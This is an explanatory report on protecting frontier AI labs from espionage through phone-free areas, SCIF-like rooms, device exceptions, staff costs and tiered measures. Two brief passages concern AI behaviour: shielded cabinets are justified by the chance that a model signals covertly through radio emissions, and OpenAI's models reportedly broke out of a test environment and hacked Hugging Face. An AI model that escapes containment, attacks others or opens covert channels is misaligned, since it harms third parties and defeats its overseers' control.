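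Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked hundreds of pages of classified material without needing a phone at work. He first typed out what he had read, then later took printed documents home and photographed them. An Air Force investigation found that some of his colleagues and supervisors knew of suspicious behaviour and did not report it properly. A phone ban does not prevent staff from taking printed documents out of the building, and exit searches can catch this only if they are consistently done.

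After the leak, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the department's components to install systems for detecting electronic devices in their secure facilities. The order suggests that many had relied on staff to remember to leave their phones in the lockers. These cases do not show how often people break the rules, because unnoticed phones go unreported. But a lab should expect that even people who want to comply will sometimes forget they are carrying a phone, and it should not assume that a sign on the door keeps phones out.

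### RAND's fourth level and the SL5 draft

RAND's ban on personal devices at the third insight level does not stop a researcher from carrying a phone into a meeting. Starting at the fourth level, researchers may not carry phones into areas the lab designates. The SL5 draft puts everything connected to its isolated network inside "Red Zones", which follow SCIF construction rules.

| | RAND's fourth insight level | SL5 draft's Red Zone |
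|---|---|---|
| Devices | Only devices the lab manages; phones and wearables stay outside | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones, even the lab's own |
| Network | Wired only, no Wi-Fi | Wired only, with wireless parts removed or disabled |
| Sound | Isolated rooms for extremely sensitive discussions | Sound Group 3 or 4 around the whole zone |
| Windows | Noise or masking on outside windows | None, unless a safety code requires them |
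| Radio shielding | Around certain systems and meeting rooms | Around the whole zone |
| Entry and exit | Fingerprint or similar check at high-risk areas; searches on leaving secure workspaces | Two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following another person in |
| People | Two people must approve or take part for the most sensitive insights | Two authorized people present at all times |

The most important difference for audio is in the first row, where RAND's fourth level bans employees' phones but allows the lab's own laptops, which have microphones. An attacker who compromises one of those laptops can still record the room. A lab can fix this cheaply by buying laptops without microphones for these areas, or by physically disconnecting the microphones in its existing ones.

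Conference equipment poses the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that in 2018 security researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, common in hotels and conference rooms, that could have let attackers use them for covert monitoring. The SL5 draft avoids the risk by banning video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones, so people there cannot hold video calls.

The two-person requirement makes it harder to hide a recorder, because one person cannot easily plug a device into a television while a colleague watches. Cleaners and suppliers' technicians would also be watched, because the draft requires a continuous escort for anyone without its highest level of vetting. The rule fails if the two people collude, or if the second spends the whole time looking at a screen.

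Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded cabinets for the computers that process protected weights. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. One reason is that an advanced AI model might be able to communicate covertly by varying its computer's radio emissions.

A lab that wants to protect only weights and encryption keys may not need every SCIF requirement. The draft allows the lab to choose a subset according to the threat, and it could plausibly leave out sound insulation. If the lab also wants to protect insights, insulation becomes one of the most useful measures. At RAND's fifth insight level, facilities that hold the highest-value insights must meet the government's SCIF requirements.

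Certification is less settled. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the SL5 draft the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. The doubt is reasonable, since either one works for a company that loses money while the room stays closed. An outside inspector who can refuse approval would help, even without government involvement.

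### Meeting room, work floor or SCIF

A lab can start with a phone-free meeting room, which needs little more than lockers and someone to enforce the rule. Suppose 12 people attend a meeting and each phone independently has a 1 per cent chance of carrying an implant. If everyone brings their phone, the chance that at least one implant is in the room is about 11 per cent. If only one person forgets to leave their phone outside, the chance is 1 per cent. Imperfect compliance still helps, but not against an attacker who has targeted that person's phone.

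A phone-free meeting room loses much of its protection when even one person joins remotely with a phone nearby. If a researcher joins from home with a phone beside the laptop, the phone picks up everyone in the meeting through the laptop's speakers. If the researcher wears headphones, the phone still picks up their own voice. For the most sensitive meetings, everyone should attend in person or join from another phone-free room.

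A phone-free work floor also covers desks and corridors, where colleagues debug code and explain ideas. It removes phone cameras as well, which can capture a whiteboard or screen in one picture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 trial at companies in eight countries, in which testers obtained sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts just by looking. Taking phones away prevents visitors from photographing what they see, although they can still look.

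| Threat | Phone-free meeting room | Phone-free work floor | Full SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| An implant recording a planned meeting | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| An implant recording talk at desks | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| A recorder hidden by someone with access | No effect without searches | No effect without searches | Makes it harder |
| Listening through walls or windows | No effect without insulation | No effect without insulation | Largely stops it |
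| Signals escaping from computers | No effect | No effect | Reduces them as far as the specialists require |
| Someone repeating what they heard | No effect | No effect | No effect |

"Stops it" assumes that people follow the rule and that no other device in the area has a working microphone.

For a lab mainly concerned about compromised phones, a phone-free work floor is probably the best choice for the teams with the most valuable insights. Banning phones only from a meeting room doesn't protect the casual conversations elsewhere, in which people are least careful. A full SCIF adds protection mainly against attackers who use equipment other than phones, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether that protection justifies its cost.

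None of these areas makes it safe to use a phone for sign-in, because employees collect their phones on the way out.

### A Bluetooth hearing aid

A researcher on a phone-free floor might wear a hearing aid that streams calls from a phone. The hearing aid has a microphone that is always on and a radio that can send sound elsewhere, the two things the lab most wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a flaw from late 2025 in a Google Bluetooth protocol. The flaw let attackers pair with audio devices without permission and eavesdrop through them.

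The lab should not respond by moving the researcher to less interesting work. US law generally requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff. A rule that excludes people who need medical devices would also encourage others to hide theirs.

The best solution is for the lab to buy the researcher a hearing aid without a radio, or one whose radio an audiologist can switch off. The researcher could keep their ordinary one for use outside. If no such model meets the researcher's needs, the lab can hold sensitive discussions in a shielded room, where the hearing aid still amplifies sound but its Bluetooth signal cannot reach a phone or an attacker outside. Shielding does not help if the device can store recordings, so the security team should check whether it can before approving it.

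The approval should cover one device and its current software, because a new model or a firmware update may add features that the security team has not seen. Colleagues do not need to know why somebody has an exception, and the person at the door needs to know only that the device is on the approved list.

### A smartwatch

A smartwatch may have a microphone, storage and its own mobile connection, and most people who wear one do not need it for medical reasons. RAND's fourth level includes wearables among the devices kept outside. A lab should not exempt fitness bands, because guards cannot be expected to know which models have microphones.

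People forget to leave watches outside more easily than phones because they are wearing them. If someone notices a watch on a colleague's wrist 40 minutes into a meeting, the wearer should take it out of the room immediately and report it, and the security team can decide whether to examine it. The chance that the watch was recording is small, but the team should note what people discussed in case a later investigation finds an implant.

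The lab should not penalize an employee the first time they bring a device into a phone-free area by mistake. An employee who expects a penalty will hide a watch under a sleeve rather than report it, and the lab won't learn that it was in the room. Repeated mistakes or attempts to conceal a device may justify a penalty. If someone relies on a watch to detect falls or an irregular heartbeat, the lab should treat it as a medical device and look for a substitute without a microphone.

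### A conversation continued in a café

Two researchers discuss a new training method for an hour in an insulated room, then collect their phones and walk to a café. With the phones on the table, one of them solves a problem from the meeting and explains the answer in three sentences. An implant on either phone can record this explanation, the most useful part of the discussion, and the attacker does not have to search through an hour of background to find it.

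RAND's fourth security level reserves discussion of extremely sensitive insights for isolated rooms. The fifth level's stricter rule expressly covers personal conversations in uncontrolled places. That rule is hard to enforce because the lab cannot hear those conversations, and eavesdropping on its staff would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

The lab can give people less reason to talk outside the phone-free area by putting a kitchen and comfortable seats inside it and leaving some rooms unbooked for conversations that overrun. A researcher who has an idea while away from the area could write a few words on paper that mean nothing to anyone else, such as "ask about Tuesday's graph", and explain when they return.

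If they cannot wait, talking on a walk without phones is safer than talking in a café with them. Someone could still overhear or record the conversation with a directional microphone, but the attacker would need that person nearby at the right moment, whereas a compromised phone is already close enough to record.

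## What these designs cost researchers

A researcher who follows all these rules carries hardware keys, works on two computers, reads no work chat at home and leaves a phone in a locker several times a day. The equipment is cheap for a frontier lab. Lost time, slower collaboration and less contact with home are bigger drawbacks, and they may persuade good candidates to work elsewhere.

The table gives rough judgements of what each measure costs.

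| Measure | Money | Time | Collaboration | Private life | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | About $100 per person | Seconds per sign-in | Little effect | Keys to carry when travelling | Little effect |
| Separate work phone | A phone and a contract | A second device to charge and update | Little effect | Two phones to carry | Little effect |
| No work chat on phones | None | Slower answers outside the office | Hard on teams in distant time zones | Quieter evenings | Could help or hurt |
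| Dedicated workstation | A second computer | Minutes a day moving files | Harder to share work quickly | Less freedom to work from home | Some effect |
| Phone-free area | Lockers, doors and guards | Minutes a day at the door | Remote colleagues miss conversations | Family cannot ring directly | Probably the largest effect |

### Keys, work phones and second computers

Two security keys cost $100, assuming $50 each. Google's rollout suggests that keys are more convenient than codes, but most of its staff were already used to USB devices, and the change may be harder for people who sign in with their phones. The main drawback is that a researcher who loses their keys can be locked out for days if the recovery process is strict.

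A work phone is little trouble beyond having to carry it. Taking chat off phones is harder on some teams. San Francisco is eight hours behind London, so colleagues in the two cities who work nine to five are never at their desks at the same time. A one-line answer from a phone in the evening can save the other person a day's wait. The lab can let staff answer from a work laptop at home, but they will answer less often if they have to open a laptop to do it. Other staff may be glad not to get work messages at dinner.

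Researchers with a dedicated workstation lose time whenever they move text or code between computers. If each transfer takes three minutes, including checks, a researcher who makes five a day loses 15 minutes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no prices, but they describe how the burden grows with each insight level. At the second level, where a lab manages the phones that open sensitive systems, the added burden is small compared with the benefit. At the third, where personal devices are banned from AI research, staff begin to notice the constraints. The fourth and fifth levels are likely to change how the whole organisation works.

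### A phone-free area for 1,000 researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers each enter a phone-free area four times a day, and each entry takes two minutes, including putting the phone away and collecting it later.

1,000 × 4 × 2 minutes = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 hours a day

Each researcher loses eight minutes of an eight-hour day, or 1.7 per cent. Together they lose the working time of about 17 full-time researchers.

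Two keys each would cost the same lab a one-time $100,000. If an hour of a researcher's time costs the lab $200, the entries cost about $26,700 a day, which adds up to more than the price of the keys in four days and about $6.1 million over 230 working days. The $200 is a guess, and probably a low one for a frontier lab, but the keys would still be far cheaper at half that figure.

The two minutes also exclude time spent queuing. Suppose everyone arrives between 9:00 and 9:30 and passes through interlocking doors that admit one person every 20 seconds. One set of doors admits 90 people in half an hour, so the lab would need 12 sets. With only six, the last person to arrive would wait about 25 minutes. Staggered starting times would shorten the queues, and a kitchen and toilets inside the area would let people go out less often. If the average researcher entered twice a day instead of four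 times, the lab would halve the loss.

The 1.7 per cent estimate covers only time spent at the door. It leaves out two effects that are hard to measure. A researcher who has to leave the area to look up a bank code may lose their train of thought as well as two minutes. On the other hand, some people concentrate better without a phone.

### Carers and medical devices

For some staff, being hard to reach is a bigger burden than losing eight minutes a day. A parent with a sick child, or someone whose elderly father lives alone, needs to know that an urgent call will reach them. INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life*, from an association of US intelligence agencies and contractors, argues that employers must provide phone lockers and keep them accessible during breaks. It also recommends more places where staff can go online for personal communication.

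Employees who keep their phones in lockers can make calls at lunch, but they may miss an urgent call from their child's school during the morning. A lab can solve this cheaply with a reception desk that answers a landline at all hours and sends a person in to fetch the employee. Staff then give the number to schools, doctors and relatives. An attacker could ring the desk to lure someone out of a meeting, but would gain little from it. Employees do lose some privacy, because the receptionist learns who is calling them, including medical clinics.

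People who depend on medical devices face extra paperwork. *ICD 124*, the US intelligence directive on electronic medical devices in secure facilities, requires approval before a device first enters and a new request whenever its capabilities change or the approval expires. The *MEDPED Fact Sheet* from Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, requires a separate form for each device and each companion part. The *Medical Device Review Worksheet* (2024), used at the US Department of Energy's headquarters, adds a yearly review and requires further approval to take the device to another site. If a lab copied all these rules, an employee with two devices and one companion part who worked at two offices would need six approvals and then six reviews every year.

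Some requests to bring in a medical device fail. At Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, *Medically Necessary Devices* bars a device from restricted areas if it can record or transmit and that function cannot be turned off. It also excludes optional accessories and heart monitors worn for fitness.

INSA calls the registration process convoluted and inconsistent between agencies, and warns that some employees may decline to visit a site because the rules are unclear or the process humiliates them. ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024), a white paper from a non-profit that brings government and industry together, says that keeping people from prescribed devices puts their health at risk, hinders their work and creates legal liability. Chen, O’Donnell and colleagues wrote in *An Invisible Insider Threat* (2020) that more intelligence employees were relying on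 devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps.

These papers describe problems but don't report how many people have them. A private lab can avoid much of this trouble. It has one security team, so it can issue one approval that covers every office. It can also accept over-the-counter devices without a doctor's note, as *ICD 124* generally does. A new employee could complete the forms before the first day instead of in front of a guard.

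### Recruitment

US intelligence agencies have the longest experience of asking skilled people to work without phones. Federal News Network reports that they have trouble recruiting and keeping staff with security clearances and are considering new ways of working. INSA's *New Paper Offers Recommendations to Reimagine SCIF Life* (2023) warns that the best cleared candidates are increasingly unwilling to compromise on how they live, and suggests bonuses for work inside secure facilities. *Moving to the Unclassified*, a RAND report by Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018), found that remote work could help agencies recruit and retain staff and give them better access to outside experts. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, makes a similar case in *The Future of the IC Workplace*.

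These sources agree, but they are weak evidence about AI labs. They argue for reform and do not separate the effect of giving up phones from the effects of long clearance checks, government pay or fixed hours. Most intelligence staff also do nearly all their work in secure rooms, while a lab might need a phone-free floor for only a fifth of its researchers.

Unlike agency staff, a researcher who dislikes one lab's rules can move to a competitor with looser ones and do much the same work. If several labs adopted phone-free floors together, none would lose candidates to the others over the phone ban, though all might still lose some to universities and start-ups.

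### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI has already tried a measure whose main drawback is that it restricts collaboration. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report of 8 July 2025 that the company had tightened controls on sensitive information and vetting of staff. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes the policy, called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces.

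The best-known complaint about OpenAI's tenting policy comes from one anonymous person familiar with it, who said "you either had everything or nothing". Someone who needed a single result from a project had to be admitted to all of it or manage without. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Nobody has published a measure of the delay. OpenAI has since refined the policy, according to McKay, which suggests that the company took the complaint seriously.

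Suppose 60 researchers work on six projects, with ten on each. Without tenting, any two can discuss their work, which makes 1,770 possible pairs. With tenting, only the 45 pairs within each project can, or 270 in all. An implant on one researcher's phone then exposes one project instead of six, but the lab has ruled out 85 per cent of the pairs, and with them conversations in which somebody might have noticed that one team had already solved another's problem.

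Most of those conversations would never have happened, so the real loss is smaller than 85 per cent. The usual remedy is to let a few senior people into every tent, but an implant on one of their phones then exposes all six projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid this for the most sensitive projects at their fifth level. They acknowledge that the rule is especially hard to follow in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. A lab could reduce the "everything or nothing" problem by letting a project release single results, such as a recommended setting, without the reasoning behind them.

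Constantin reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's offices had physical "tented spaces" and turnstiles, with public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, though neither company's arrangement necessarily keeps phones out.

### The dispute over speed at OpenAI

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. AsiaOne reports that some employees who raised concerns with executives and the board came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

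*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, describes another warning, in which two employees emailed top executives that the company was not adequately monitoring and securing its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

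In response to the employees' concerns, OpenAI said it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It called its recent actions evidence that the security programme was working. The strongest support for its reply is a report that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which would show that it can sometimes give up speed for security. But the figure comes from one anonymous source, who did not give the number of engineers or say how long they would stay.

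Events that summer also count against the absolute form of DePue's claim. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training and kept its largest planned runs on hold. New safeguards added an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) adds that many research workloads stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

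OpenAI therefore slowed its work to improve security, but only after a public failure, and mainly to control its own models. This doesn't show that it would accept a similar delay to keep spies from listening to its researchers. Executives face much less pressure to prevent implants than model escapes, because a successful implant may leave no sign for years, while an escaped model attacks other companies and makes headlines.

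The pause suggests how a lab might overcome that reluctance. OpenAI's own policy committed it to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of cyber risk, and an unreleased model called Astra had reached that level. A lab could make a similar commitment about phones, such as opening a phone-free floor before it starts training a model above a certain capability. Executives who wanted to put speed first would then have to break a written promise.

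A lab that accepts 20 per cent more computing on some of its training could presumably also accept losing 1.7 per cent of its researchers' time to the phone-free area. The comparison is imperfect because a lab can buy more computers but cannot easily hire 17 more researchers of the same quality.

### Where RAND's experts disagreed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the measures that would most disrupt work. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential for defending against state attackers.

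Experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it would be expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed mainly about whether a particular lab's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

Professional experience may explain part of the disagreement over shielded rooms. People who investigate network intrusions see attackers succeed through stolen passwords and unpatched software, so they see shielding as taking money from more urgent fixes, while people who have worked in intelligence know of hidden microphones and break-ins that never became public. Each group has seen a biased sample of attacks. The cybersecurity experts are probably right about what a lab should fix first, because a shielded room doesn't stop an attacker from intercepting login codes sent by text message. Their argument is weaker for a lab that has already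 secured its accounts, because a state would then have more reason to bug the building or break in.

Three of the participants had expertise in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the study is a better guide to what security professionals think than to what researchers would tolerate. This limitation matters because the strictest levels go far beyond phone lockers. At the fourth level, a lab would restrict foreign travel, review employees' social media posts, require them to report relationships and allow remote work only from approved fixed locations. The benchmark for the fifth level includes on-site living quarters. Many researchers who would willingly give up a phone for the day might resign over these measures.

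### The case for preparing early

The SL5 Task Force recommends that labs accept some of these burdens now and postpone the rest. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's non-profit host, the Institute for Security and Technology, sets a target of three to six months between a lab's decision and full protection.

The task force's argument depends on how long construction takes. A lab can change a sign-in rule in an afternoon, but it cannot quickly build a secure floor, vet its staff or persuade a chip maker to redesign a product. If the floor takes two years to build and the lab starts only when the threat becomes obvious, its researchers work without it for two years, whereas they might wait six months if the lab had already built it.

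Early preparation mostly costs money. The lab can build the floor with sound insulation and space for lockers, then let staff keep their phones until it decides to ban them there. While phones are allowed, researchers lose no time at the door and the lab avoids the recruitment problem.

A lab may never activate this plan, because the competition that discourages security today will still discourage it later. Even if the lab does activate it, attackers may already have been listening. An untried rule is also likely to fail on its first day. The lab should therefore hold regular phone-free weeks on the new floor to find out, rather than guess, how long the queues are, who needs an exception and how much work slows down.

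### Tiering measures by role

A lab can reduce the total time lost by applying the strictest measures only to the people who need them. If 200 of the 1,000 researchers work in the phone-free area, the daily loss falls from 133 hours to about 27.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff, based on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Vetting and monitoring become stricter with each level. Employees' obligations do too, ranging from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to restrictions on what they may do after they leave.

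A single scale works for vetting but less well for phone rules, because access to weights and knowledge of insights require different measures, and many people have only one of the two.

| Role | Route to the weights | Knows valuable insights | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | No | No | Hardware keys |
| Help-desk worker who can reset sign-ins | Yes | No | Keys, a dedicated workstation and no work access from phones |
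| Researcher without server access | No | Yes | Keys, no sensitive work on phones and a phone-free floor |
| Engineer who runs the weight-holding servers | Yes | Often | All of these |

Everyone gets keys because they cost little. Only the second and fourth roles need a dedicated workstation, and only people who discuss valuable insights need to leave their phones outside. Senior executives usually belong with the researchers because they hear about the most important results, even if they never write code.

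Attackers may respond to tiering by targeting the least protected employee, but this helps them reach the weights only if that employee's account provides a route to them. A salesperson's phone gives an attacker no route to the servers, provided that nobody grants access because of a message sent from it.

The objection is stronger for insights, which spread through conversation. Suppose 200 researchers on a phone-free floor know a new training method, and 40 colleagues in a lower tier have heard about it over lunch. If each phone independently has a 1 per cent chance of carrying an implant, the chance that at least one of those 40 colleagues' phones does is about 33 per cent. Without any phone-free floor, all 240 phones would be exposed and the chance would be about 91 per cent. Tiering still helps here, but a state that identifies one of the 40 can target that person's phone, with a much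 higher chance of success than 33 per cent.

The lab should therefore assign tiers by what people know as well as what they can access, and review them whenever someone changes project. It should also keep the tier list confidential, because an attacker could use it to choose targets. To find mistakes, the lab can have a test team take over a lowest-tier account, with its owner's consent, and try to reach the weights or learn about a protected project. If the team succeeds, the lab has either put someone in the wrong tier or overlooked a route between tiers.
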